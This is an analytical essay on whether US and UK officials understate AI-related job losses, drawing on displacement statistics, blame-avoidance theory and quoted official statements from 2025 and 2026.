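# Government messaging on automation job losses and the record of past aid to displaced workers

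## Job displacement, official messaging and what would count as understatement

On May 11, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told CNBC that current data showed no sign of anyone losing a job to artificial intelligence (AI), according to *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs* (Lee, 2026). A month later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite every effort to prevent it.

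Hassett spoke about the present and Amodei about the future, so both may be right. But in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei had already accused governments and AI companies of "sugar-coating" the losses ahead. His accusation raises two questions about official messaging, meaning what ministers, heads of government and their economic advisers say in public about jobs. The first is whether governments do sugar-coat the losses, and the second is whether fear of voters explains it if they do. Earlier governments faced similar questions when imports, machines and the decline of old industries put people out of work, and some promised to help those people.

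### What counts as displacement

Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs the work done there, not because of the worker's conduct. The official US definition covers wage and salary workers aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports 7.4 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million for 2021 to 2023. Of the 7.4 million, 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years.

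None of the three reasons mentions technology. A clerk replaced by a chatbot and a clerk who lost her job when her employer merged two offices would both say the employer had abolished their position, the reason 44.4 percent of the longer-serving group gave. So the survey includes people who lost their jobs to AI but does not separate them from other displaced workers. It also leaves out the self-employed, such as a freelance translator whose clients switch to software.

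Displacement also excludes people who were never hired. In November 2025, Hassett said that companies with more productive workers increasingly saw no need to hire new graduates, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Productivity Gains May Lead to Temporary Employment Downturn*. These graduates are harmed but not displaced, so an official can concede slower hiring while denying displacement without contradicting himself.

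AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist with. It differs from usage, which is how much people in the occupation already use AI. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage, according to an analysis from Brookings, the Washington research institute. Different measures of exposure also give different results. Since they include tasks where AI would help a worker as well as tasks where it would replace one, a finding that AI could affect 40 percent of a country's jobs would not be a forecast that 40 percent will disappear.

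### Gross loss, net loss and the people in between

Gross job loss is the number of jobs that disappear over a period. Net job loss subtracts the jobs that employers create over the same period. Suppose a hypothetical country has a labor force of 5 million people, 250,000 of whom are unemployed at the start of a year. During that year, employers lay off 100,000 people and create 110,000 jobs elsewhere. Laid-off workers take 30,000 of the new jobs, and people who were already unemployed take the other 80,000.

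| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 4,750,000 | 4,760,000 |
| Unemployed | 250,000 | 240,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Laid off during the year and still out of work | | 70,000 |

A minister could truthfully announce that employment had risen, unemployment had fallen and there was no net job loss, even if 100,000 people had lost their jobs and 70,000 of them had not found another.

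In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) describes the same pattern at National Australia Bank, which has announced a mass sacking in most years since 2010 without any change in its total employment. Officials can switch from gross job losses to net employment in the middle of an answer. When a Fox presenter asked Hassett about layoffs at UPS and Amazon, he expressed sympathy for anyone who loses a job, then turned to job creation (Mediaite, *Fox Host Grills Kevin Hassett Over AI-Related Layoffs*). Critics can make the opposite mistake by adding up announced layoffs and ignoring hiring.

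The period a forecast covers also matters. PoliticsHome has described projections for Britain in which new kinds of work replace the jobs lost to AI, but only after a five-year delay. In the most damaging version, the delay is ten years, three million jobs are lost, and redundancies peak at 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s, with re-employment picking up in the 2040s. PoliticsHome adds that this version is not thought "particularly likely", but it shows how a forecast of little net job loss over twenty years could be correct and still be of no use to someone laid off in year eight.

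### What losing the job costs

This matters because, although many displaced workers soon find equivalent work, those with long service can lose a large share of their earnings for years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan give the standard estimate, from their earlier research, in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* High-seniority workers who lost jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s were still earning about 25 percent less five years later than they would have if they had kept their jobs. At that rate, a worker on $50,000 who would have reached $54,000 by the fifth year would earn $40,500 instead.

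Most of that loss comes from lower pay in the next job rather than from the months without work. Jacobson and colleagues give two main reasons. Some of what a long-serving employee knows, such as the firm's processes, products and people, is of little use to another employer. And firms that promote from within tend to hire outsiders at the bottom, so a displaced supervisor may have to start again as a junior. If these reasons are right, the loss should grow with length of service, and in records from Washington State it did. Four years after losing their jobs, workers who had been with the employer for about two years earned 10 percent less than before, those with three to six years' service 23 percent less, and those with more than six years about 30 percent less.

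Headline figures can also miss displacement after a worker finds a new job. A supervisor who takes a junior post at three-quarters of her old pay no longer counts as unemployed, though most of her lost earnings are still to come.

It is uncertain how far the 25 percent figure applies to office workers in the 2020s. It comes from one state in a bad period, and losses were larger around Pittsburgh and in other places where employment was falling. Older studies that Jacobson and colleagues cite also put white-collar workers' losses at roughly half those of blue-collar workers. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of workers with catastrophic losses drive the average, while most recover quickly. Even workers of the same age, sex and education who lost jobs at the same firm fared very differently, so a government cannot easily identify in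 advance who will need the most help.

The latest US figures are mixed. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' January 2026 survey, 66.1 percent of long-serving workers displaced over the previous three years had jobs again, about the same share as two years earlier. But among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. Nothing in the survey links the fall to AI.

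### Compensation, adjustment and the comparison with trade

Governments can respond to such losses in two ways, and most programs mix them. Compensation replaces some of a worker's lost income. Adjustment assistance helps the worker into different work through retraining, job search help or money to move. The case for compensation goes back at least to 1939, when the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a government could tax those who gain from lower tariffs and pay those who lose, leaving nobody worse off (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). A net gain makes this compensation possible but does not ensure that a government will provide it.

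Leibenluft describes the losses these programs usually address as significant, persistent and concentrated in a group identifiable by industry, occupation or place. Such losses call for something other than ordinary unemployment insurance, which in the United States typically replaces about half of a displaced worker's lost earnings for only about six months.

Trade is the main historical comparison because governments said in advance that they expected freer trade to raise national income but put some workers out of work. The resulting US program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, was created in 1962 and has the longest and arguably most studied record of any such effort.

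Two limits of the comparison with trade matter as much for politics as for economics. Politicians can blame foreign competitors for imports and use tariffs to keep the imports out. When an employer buys software that does a worker's job, the worker's own company has made the choice, the supplier is often domestic, and there is no border at which to stop the software. Voters' reactions to job losses from trade may therefore be a poor guide to how they will react to losses from AI.

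The other difference is geography. Exposure to the "China shock", the rise in US imports from China chiefly in the 2000s, varied enormously between local labor markets. Brookings observes that many of the occupations most exposed to AI, including office and clerical work, are spread fairly evenly across the country. A displaced clerk may therefore find openings nearby that a factory worker in a one-industry town would not. But the even spread also makes the losses harder to see, because no single town empties out and no legislator has a closed plant to point to. Researchers also lose the contrast between hard-hit and untouched places, on which much of the evidence about trade depends.

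### When a claim understates

An official claim understates job losses if it gives a lower figure, or expresses more certainty, than the evidence at the time supported. Suppose credible estimates of the jobs lost to AI in a year range from 50,000 to 150,000. A minister who says 20,000 has understated the losses. So has one who says "60,000 and no more", which is within the range but too certain. A minister who gives the full range, or says that nobody knows which figure in it is right, has not understated the losses, even if the total turns out to be 150,000. The same standard applies in reverse to warnings of mass unemployment.

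To apply the test one has to know what kind of claim the official made, since different evidence bears on each.

Claims about present job losses have to be tested against current employment data. Hassett's statement, reported in TechRadar's *There’s no sign in the data that AI is costing anybody their job*, was narrower than a flat denial, since he limited it to "right now" and went on to mention a task force on AI's future effects. But there could be "no sign" in the data even if AI had cost many people their jobs. About 2.5 million Americans a year lost jobs to displacement of every kind from 2023 to 2025. If AI had accounted for 100,000 of them in one year, that would have been 4 percent of the year's total, and a household survey that does not ask about technology would not have revealed it. Such data can support the claim that no large effect has appeared, but not the claim that nobody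 has lost a job to AI.

Claims about future job losses rest on forecasts, and current data are a weak guide to those losses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, while Amodei had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The two positions conflict less sharply than Fortune suggested, because McCrory was describing July 2026 and Amodei a possible future. An official who used McCrory's finding to argue that the future is safe would be more certain than the evidence allows.

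Claims about cause are harder to check, because almost everyone involved has a reason to prefer one answer. Brookings warns that a chief executive would sooner credit AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic, and Quiggin suspects the airline Qantas of invoking AI to disguise ordinary outsourcing. An official who doubts a company's explanation may well be right, but the official's alternative has to be an actual cause. According to Morden (2026), in *Minister says AI not primary reason for job losses*, the Malaysian minister R. Ramanan attributed most losses to business closures, voluntary separation schemes and workforce reductions. The last two are ways of ending jobs and don't explain why employers ended them.

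Governments also make claims about who will be helped. When asked how it was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs, the British government cited, among other things, support for more than 400,000 young people and a plan to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026). These figures count people in training. Judging the help requires knowing the program's reach, meaning the share of the displaced workers it was meant for who received it, but the answer did not include the number of displaced workers.

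### Silence, optimism and honest uncertainty

Some statements that irritate critics do not understate anything. PoliticsHome quotes a reply in which the British employment minister, Diana Johnson, said that her department had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact. The lack of an assessment may seem negligent, but the reply gives no estimate that could be too low.

Optimistic statements come closer to understating job losses. Hassett told CNBC that companies adopting AI tend to see growth in revenue and even in employment, while those that do not "fall behind a little bit". This may be accurate about adopters, but it would be an understatement if he offered it as proof that workers in general are safe, because adopters may be growing at the expense of the firms that fall behind and their employees.

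An honest statement of uncertainty includes both the unwelcome evidence and the doubt about it. A British minister did this in the House of Lords in April 2026, saying that hiring had been falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI but that it remained unclear whether AI was responsible (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another British answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, was that there was "limited conclusive evidence" that AI is reducing employment. That is defensible but less informative, since evidence can be plentiful and still inconclusive.

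In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026), who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, worried about "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" but added that the risks were not certainties. An official who denies a risk claims to know that the loss will not come, and can therefore understate losses without giving a number. The understatement would not reveal the motive, because an official who misread the data could use the same words as one who sincerely believed in growth or was thinking about the next election.

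## Theories of why officeholders play down job losses

Political scientists have written since the 1980s about one possible motive, the wish to avoid blame. Their theories can explain why an official might understate job losses, but they cannot show that any official has done so.

### Weaver's argument

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias and react more strongly to losses than to gains of equal size. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, later distinguished people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equivalent gains from their tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good.

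In the hypothetical country described earlier, employers laid off 100,000 people and created 110,000 jobs. Suppose each new job wins the government one vote and each layoff loses it two. The government gains 110,000 votes and loses 200,000, even though employment rose. If it could persuade half of the angry voters that someone else was to blame for the layoffs, it would keep 100,000 votes, nearly as many as it gained from the new jobs.

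Politicians who care mainly about policy face the same pressure, because they have to stay in office to carry it out. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) quotes Weaver's remark that officeholders who fail to avoid blame "are likely to find themselves unemployed".

One strategy is agenda limitation, which means keeping a question from coming up. For example, a government could leave technology out of its surveys of displaced workers or delay publishing a forecast. Scapegoating means blaming others, such as executives who hired too many people after the pandemic. Passing the buck means handing the problem to someone else, often a commission or task force. Politicians on the unpopular side of an issue can also switch to the popular one, which Weaver calls jumping on the bandwagon. For example, a minister who had promoted AI at work for two years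 might start supporting limits on it once the polls turned.

All of these also have legitimate uses. Executives may really have hired too many people, and a task force may be the best way to find out what is happening.

According to Weaver's 2013 paper, President George W. Bush's 2001 commission on Social Security, the US public pension system, offered several options instead of one recommendation to avoid giving opponents a target before the 2002 elections. Most such commissions fail. One that succeeded laid the basis for a 1983 law that stabilized Social Security for decades, but without a deal the program would have run short of money for full benefits within months. If that is the usual pattern, a task force on AI and jobs would settle little until something forced a decision.

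Weaver also concluded that politicians will give up power to avoid blame, even where using it would bring them credit. They can do this by adopting automatic rules. If a law lengthened unemployment benefits whenever unemployment passed a set level, ministers would lose the chance to announce relief, but nobody could accuse them of failing to act. Politicians can switch such rules off, though, and in Sweden and Germany they softened automatic pension cuts before elections.

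### Before and after the anger starts

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sorts these strategies by method. The AI examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Strategy | How it limits blame | What it might look like for AI job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Moves formal responsibility elsewhere | Leaving retraining to states, employers or an independent body |
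| Policy | Removes discretion, or favors whatever will attract least criticism | Subsidizing AI adoption now and postponing any tax or restriction until after the election |
| Presentational | Changes what people think about the loss or its cause | Answering a question about layoffs with a figure for net employment |

Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which aims to keep a loss from becoming a public issue and to prepare defenses in case it does, from reactive blame avoidance, which starts once people are angry. Agency and policy strategies are mostly anticipatory. A minister who hands retraining to an outside body the week after a mass layoff will convince few people, so by then presentation is nearly the only strategy left. But a minister who avoided blame in advance by keeping the subject quiet cannot easily take credit later for having dealt with it.

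According to Hinterleitner and Sager, people blame an officeholder only when they perceive a loss and hold the officeholder responsible for it. Job losses from AI seem to meet both conditions only weakly. Losses attract the most attention when they are sudden and concentrated, which is less likely with AI because clerical work is spread evenly, and employers rather than ministers choose the software. A government may therefore expect less blame for AI job losses than for the closure of a steelworks, and have less reason to play them down.

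Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, an essay on US party strategy, that a party gains little by campaigning against a trend it presides over. Republicans have hosted technology executives and publicly endorsed large AI construction projects, so Leicht doubts that voters would believe an anti-AI message from the party.

Once anger breaks out, Hood and colleagues expected officeholders to retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. For AI, that might mean going from "there is no sign of it" to "employers are doing this" to an apology and a compensation scheme. Denial can also mean conceding some losses but presenting them as short-term pain for long-term gain, or attacking the motives of the people raising the alarm.

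To test this, Hood and colleagues coded how ministers and officials responded to about 100 days of newspaper criticism after two British exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. The responses fit the theory only loosely. Ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility, and they tended to make partial admissions first, but neither episode opened with denial alone. The exam failures are also a distant comparison for AI job losses, because a school-leaver with a missing grade knows at once that something has gone wrong and roughly whom to blame, while a laid-off clerk may not.

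The Scottish case shows that an official figure can be far too low when nobody yet knows the scale of a problem. Just before results day, the exam agency told the Scottish government that missing results affected about 4,000 candidates, but the eventual total was 16,748. In England, the early official estimates were too high.

Voters may not punish losses as these theories assume. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, points to findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits. That might be because governments make cuts only when they expect to escape punishment. Politicians may also overestimate the danger, in which case some blame avoidance is a mistake. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in survey experiments that executives who accepted blame in a crisis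 kept more support than those who deflected it.

### An illustrative model

A small model helps show when an official who cares only about votes benefits from offering reassurance. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Warning the public about job losses costs the official A points of support now, whether or not the losses come. Let q be the probability that large losses arrive before the next election. If they do, an official who reassured the public pays an extra D points in lost credibility and P points for the preparation that never happened. The losses may hurt the official in other ways too, but they would do so after a warning as well, so that part cancels out. Reassurance pays when

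A > q × (D + P)

Let A be 1 and D + P be 4. At q = 0.2, the expected loss from having reassured people is 0.8 points, which is less than 1, so the official does better to reassure them. At q = 0.4, the expected loss is 1.6 points, so the official does better to warn them. The two choices are equally good at q = 0.25.

So the message should change as losses approach, possibly abruptly. Even a slight change in the outlook, with q rising from 0.24 to 0.26, would turn a reassuring official into a worried one.

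An honest official would also sound more worried as q rose, so a change of tone would not prove the motive. The election calendar offers a better test. If large losses have a 10 percent chance of starting in any given year, the chance that they start before the election is 34 percent with four years to go, 27 percent with three and 19 percent with two. The vote-minded official would therefore warn people early in the term and reassure them later, while an honest official would give the same annual risk throughout.

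The result also depends on what voters reward and expect. If they reward relief after a disaster but not preparation for it, as some research on elections suggests, P falls to zero. With D = 2, the official then does better to reassure even at q = 0.4. If voters already expect the worst, a warning may do the official little political harm. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that 66 percent of a comparison group from the United States, Germany and Italy thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. If A were only 0.5, the official would do better to warn even at q = 0.2.

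The model leaves out silence, which may well be the most common choice. An official who says nothing avoids A and most of D. By this reasoning, officials would reassure people mainly when asked a direct question.

### Rival explanations

Avoiding blame is only one reason for officeholders to sound calm about job losses. At least five others are plausible, and several could apply to the same official.

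Officials may simply be reporting what the data show. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay by a researcher who has studied the China shock, makes a good case for this. Recent US graduates now have a slightly higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but that reversal dates from late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5 percent, and only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

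If this explanation is right, opposition parties and independent agencies that look at the same figures should mostly agree with ministers, and officials should report the unwelcome figures too. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) describes white-collar employment falling during strong economic growth, and compares it to US manufacturing in the 2000s, when workers in one sector suffered while the overall numbers were fine. An official who mentioned only the overall numbers would be leaving out the unwelcome ones.

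A second possibility is that officials sincerely expect technology to create jobs as it has before. According to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025), Jacob Helberg likened AI to the computer revolution, in which people might be displaced but other opportunities would emerge. He thus conceded some gross job loss. Officials who believe this should keep saying it after they leave office, and the first wave of layoffs should not change their view much, since they expected one. If they are instead trying to avoid blame, their message should change in both situations.

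Some governments may play down job losses because they want their country to adopt AI before its rivals do. If the first country to adopt it gains a lasting economic and military lead, a scare that slowed adoption might destroy more jobs than it saved. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) describes a Trump administration that publicly treated deregulation and heavy investment as necessary to outpace China, while other leaders of its movement warned of millions of lost jobs. If this explanation is right, officials should be most reassuring when legislators are considering restrictions on AI, and should speak more freely about job losses in industries with no strategic value. An opposition party that also wanted the country to adopt AI first would have the same reason to reassure people, even with no record in office to defend.

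The AI industry can influence officials without bribing them. Officials may learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that sell it, and parties need money. Leicht expects that if Republicans turned against AI, they would lose a sizable amount in donations as well as their alliance with the technology right. If influence is the main cause, politicians' tone should vary with who funds them, and opposition politicians with the same donors should sound like the government. But the industry is divided in what it says about job losses. Amodei's warnings go well beyond anything most ministers have said, so a government influenced by AI companies could as easily sound alarmed as reassuring.

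The most public-spirited reason for a calm tone is that alarm can itself destroy jobs. Suppose a finance minister announces that a tenth of office jobs may disappear within five years. Office workers start saving in case they lose theirs, the businesses they buy from stop hiring, and people lose jobs that AI would not have taken. Axios, reporting Amodei's complaint about sugar-coating, listed fear of "spooking workers" and fear of losing ground to China among the reasons Washington said little. Officials with this motive should be most guarded when the economy is weak, and might prepare for losses privately while sounding calm in public. Central bankers should be at least as guarded as ministers, even though they face no voters.

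The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for people who do not hold elected office.

| Explanation | Opposition parties | Independent agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | Warn more than the government, then soften on taking office | Speak more freely than ministers |
| Reporting the data | Mostly agree with the government | Mostly agree with ministers |
| Faith in new jobs | Divide by economic outlook, in or out of office | Reassure where their economists share that outlook |
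| Race with other countries | Reassure if they share the aim | Report losses freely unless they also have a role in the race |
| Industry influence | Reassure if they have the same donors | Speak freely where the industry has no hold on them |
| Fear of causing alarm | Hold back if they worry about the economy | Choose their words as carefully as ministers, or more so |

A party that changes its message when it enters or leaves government would be the strongest evidence, because its ideology and many of its donors would stay the same. A weaker test is to compare governing and opposition parties with similar outlooks. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) did this across 33 parliaments and found that governing parties were more inclined to present AI as an opportunity. That is consistent with blame avoidance, but the opposition parties' own incentives could also explain the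 difference.

### Challengers and the missing backlash

Weaver's 2013 paper is mostly about how politicians direct blame at their opponents, which he calls blame-generating. The bias that makes incumbents fear bad news also makes that news useful to their opponents. A challenger who predicts mass unemployment can claim foresight if it comes and may lose little if it does not, since few voters will remember the prediction. Chueri and Törnberg cite an October 2025 report from Senator Bernie Sanders warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade. At the 2023 to 2025 rate, about 25 million workers would lose their jobs to displacement from all causes in ten years.

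*AI’s real job threat is to Washington, not workers*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, suggests a motive beyond winning votes. It warns that politicians will exploit fear of job losses to expand the state, even if AI causes little disruption. Whatever the motive, a gap between what the government and the opposition say about job losses could come from exaggeration by the opposition as easily as from understatement by the government, and only comparing their claims with the evidence can show which.

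Challengers have used this opportunity less than Weaver's theory would suggest. Battiston and colleagues observe that AI and automation hardly feature in party platforms in Europe or the United States, although 64 percent of the comparison group in their late 2024 experiment wanted politicians to intervene. The experiment had 11,418 participants, some of whom read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about these technologies. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization overall. They add that parties may be waiting to take a position until the effects are clearer. This would explain why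 both challengers and incumbents say little, whereas blame avoidance would explain only the incumbents' silence.

There may also be little anger to exploit until people can see unemployment rising. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that a real backlash would require the unemployment rate to rise by at least two percentage points and many people to believe that AI is to blame. The essay calls the figure arbitrary but supports it with recent estimates that link each extra point of unemployment to a loss of about one point in the incumbent party's share of the presidential vote. A loss of two points would have defeated Trump in 2024. Those estimates come from ordinary downturns, in which output falls along with employment, so they may not hold if AI destroys jobs while the economy grows.

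Whether officeholders play down job losses may depend on whose voters lose their jobs. Leicht notes that the young, urban, white-collar workers most exposed to AI lean Democratic, and suggests that Republicans could present the losses as a trade for blue-collar work building AI infrastructure. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* casts doubt on this approach, citing research that voters judge the economy by how their neighbors and people like themselves are doing. A Republican electrician whose daughter cannot find an office job may therefore blame the government too.

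If a backlash does depend on visible unemployment, D in the model stays close to zero while the unemployment rate is low. Reassurance would then do an incumbent almost no political harm for years, even as individual workers lost their jobs, but could do serious harm within a few months of a recession.

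## What governments say: official statements and parliamentary speeches

In 2025 and 2026, US officials mostly predicted that AI would not cause mass unemployment. British ministers more often acknowledged a risk to jobs and stressed that its size was uncertain. Few officials in either country said that AI would destroy no jobs, and some warned of losses.

### Predictions

In March 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that there was "too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs", according to Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). Three months later, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said he did not expect "a giant wave of unemployment". His reason, according to HRD's *White House AI czar downplays AI’s impact on employment*, was that it is easier to replace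 pieces of a job than the whole job.

Sacks may well be right about that, but people can lose their jobs even when AI does only part of the work. If AI takes over 30 percent of each clerk's work in an office of ten, the employer may need only seven clerks. Sacks expected workers to fill the time they saved with other tasks, but that would protect all ten clerks only if the employer wanted the extra work.

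Sacks was replying to Amodei, who had warned that unemployment could reach 20 percent within five years. HRD reports that Sacks did not expect a rate that high. He could be right even if job losses were very large. In a labor force of about 170 million, a rise in the unemployment rate from 4 to 10 percent would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. In August 2025, Vance rejected a prediction that was even easier to dismiss, telling the journalist Leighton Woodhouse that he was "very skeptical" that AI would destroy everyone's job. According to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025), Woodhouse had compared the White House's optimism about AI to earlier optimism about free trade.

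In November 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to Elon Musk's vision of a future in which work is optional by saying that "there's always going to be work" (Bose, 2025, *Bessent Disagrees With Musk’s ‘Optional Work’ Future*). Bessent pointed to the history of productivity gains, which is stronger evidence about the total number of jobs than about whether the people who lose the old jobs will get the new ones.

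In February 2026, Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed a Citrini Research scenario for 2028 in which AI makes much human labor obsolete, unemployment spreads and consumer spending collapses. US stocks had fallen sharply the day after Citrini published it. Yared called the scenario "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*, and said it "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*.

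Yared presumably had in mind that whatever a country produces is also somebody's income. If AI raises production, it raises total income, so people as a whole can afford to spend more. He argued that AI would either do this or fail to deliver on its promise. This is a reasonable reply to a forecast of economic collapse, though spending could still fall for a time if most of the new income went to people who save it. It is a much weaker reply to fears about jobs, because it does not address who gets the income. If a firm uses AI to replace a clerk earning $50,000 and pays the savings to its shareholders, national income need not fall even though the clerk has lost her job.

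None of these officials gave a figure for job losses, so they could have understated the losses only by being too certain. Most hedged with "I think" or "I don't think". Yared's phrase "science fiction" was the most dismissive, but he was rejecting a particular scenario and did not claim that AI would displace no one.

President Trump went further toward conceding job losses. At a White House event for small businesses on May 4, 2026, he recalled telling someone who feared that AI would take jobs, "Well, you're probably right, maybe a little bit", before adding that it would "create a lot of jobs" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs*, 2026). He was predicting that AI would eliminate a few jobs and, apparently, create more than it eliminated.

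### Present losses and their causes

A week after Trump's concession, Hassett said there was "no sign in the data" of anyone losing a job to AI. Both statements can be true, since Hassett was talking about the present and Trump about the future.

But Hassett also discounted what some employers had said about themselves. In February the payments company Block had announced about 4,000 layoffs, nearly half its workforce. Lee quotes its chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, telling employees that the company saw "an opportunity to use AI to automate more work". Companies have reasons to credit AI for layoffs, so Ahuja's message is some evidence but not proof. Given that evidence, "no sign" is defensible only if "the data" means official statistics.

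By September, Trump was telling the British channel GB News that "so far I'm right" about AI "because it's creating millions and millions of jobs". He specified that these were construction jobs and acknowledged that "there's some negatives". Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions of' Jobs* (2026) adds that critics doubt whether data centers provide enough permanent work to justify their costs. Even if Trump's figure were right, it would leave out the jobs lost to AI, and few laid-off clerks could move straight into building data centers.

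Bessent repeated a similar claim from someone else, apparently with approval, at a G20 finance meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The transcript in PolitiQuote's *Scott Bessent*, an entry in a database of politicians' remarks, has him saying that "what we heard yesterday was that AI is increasing jobs". The entry's heading shortens this to "AI is increasing jobs", which makes him sound more certain than he was.

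In Britain, Andrew Western of the Department for Work and Pensions wrote on November 16, 2026 that there is "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" and that the government was monitoring "expected future trends" (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). His statement is more guarded than Hassett's "no sign" because it allows for some evidence.

Western was replying to Catherine Fookes, a member of his own party, who had asked what ministers had discussed about AI's effect on entry-level jobs. His sentence about replacement does not settle what that effect is, since employers can stop hiring trainees without replacing anyone. He listed entry-level opportunities among the things the government was monitoring, but gave no estimate of how many had been lost.

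Officials have said less about what is causing layoffs. The Malaysian minister R. Ramanan blamed business closures and workforce reductions more than AI. Bessent explained the public's fear instead, blaming technology companies' messaging for the backlash against AI in November 2026, just over a week after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, according to WORLD's *Bessent blames tech company messaging for AI backlash* (2026). This looks like the scapegoating that Weaver described, but Bessent has a point, since the best-known warning of mass white-collar unemployment came from the head of an AI company.

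Most recently, on December 4, a reporter asked Hassett about weak employment figures. He attributed them to a "really, really hot" labor market, with almost a million more job openings than unemployed people, and said monthly job growth can be low in such a market (Christopher, 2026, transcript in *Kevin Hassett Riffs On Disastrous Jobs Report 12-04-2026*). Neither the question nor his answer mentioned AI. If employers cannot find enough workers, slow job growth need not be a sign of displacement. But a high total of openings does not rule out displacement, because vacancies for nurses and electricians would do little to help an unemployed copywriter.

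### Who should help the displaced

Jacob Helberg, the White House adviser who had compared AI to the computer revolution, was unusually blunt about help for displaced workers. In September 2025, he told Axios that expecting the government to "hold the hands of every single person getting displaced" underestimated people's resourcefulness and the private sector's ability to adapt. He accepted that AI might displace people, rather than playing down job losses, but argued that most would manage without the government.

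Liz Kendall, then the British cabinet minister responsible for AI, read history much as Helberg did but reached the opposite conclusion. She expected some jobs to go and new ones to appear, as in earlier industrial revolutions. In the BBC's *AI minister Kendall says she doesn't use AI at work*, she called this an "inevitable jobs transition" and said the government should not leave people to cope with it alone. She proposed training as the remedy. She and Helberg disagree about the role of government, so better employment data would not resolve their disagreement.

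### Officials who warned openly

Some of the plainest official warnings came from the US central bank. On February 17, 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a speech in New York, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). He said that the labor market was stabilizing and unemployment was near its long-run level, but that job creation had been close to zero over the past year. According to Fortune (2026), he pointed to research showing falling employment among young workers in software development and customer service. He warned that for them "the short run may have long-term consequences", because starting out in a weak market can depress earnings for years. Barr also thought AI might eventually leave many workers essentially unemployable.

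A week later another governor, Lisa Cook, warned that the Federal Reserve might be unable to counter a rise in unemployment caused by AI. The central bank normally fights unemployment by cutting interest rates to encourage spending, which works when people are out of work because demand is weak. In Cook's scenario, AI has made the economy more productive and spending is strong, but people are out of work because employers no longer need what they do. A rise in unemployment then "may not indicate increased slack", she said, as quoted in Curran (2026), *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. Lower rates might mainly push up prices. Sacks had suggested that AI could raise economic growth to 4 or 5 percent a year, but if Cook is right, such growth would not by itself protect workers.

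Cook spoke on the same day that Bloomberg reported Yared's contrasting remarks about bad accounting. If ministers sound calm mainly because they fear causing alarm, central bankers should be at least as careful, but Barr and Cook spoke more frankly. This difference fits better with the explanation that ministers are avoiding blame, since neither Barr nor Cook faces voters.

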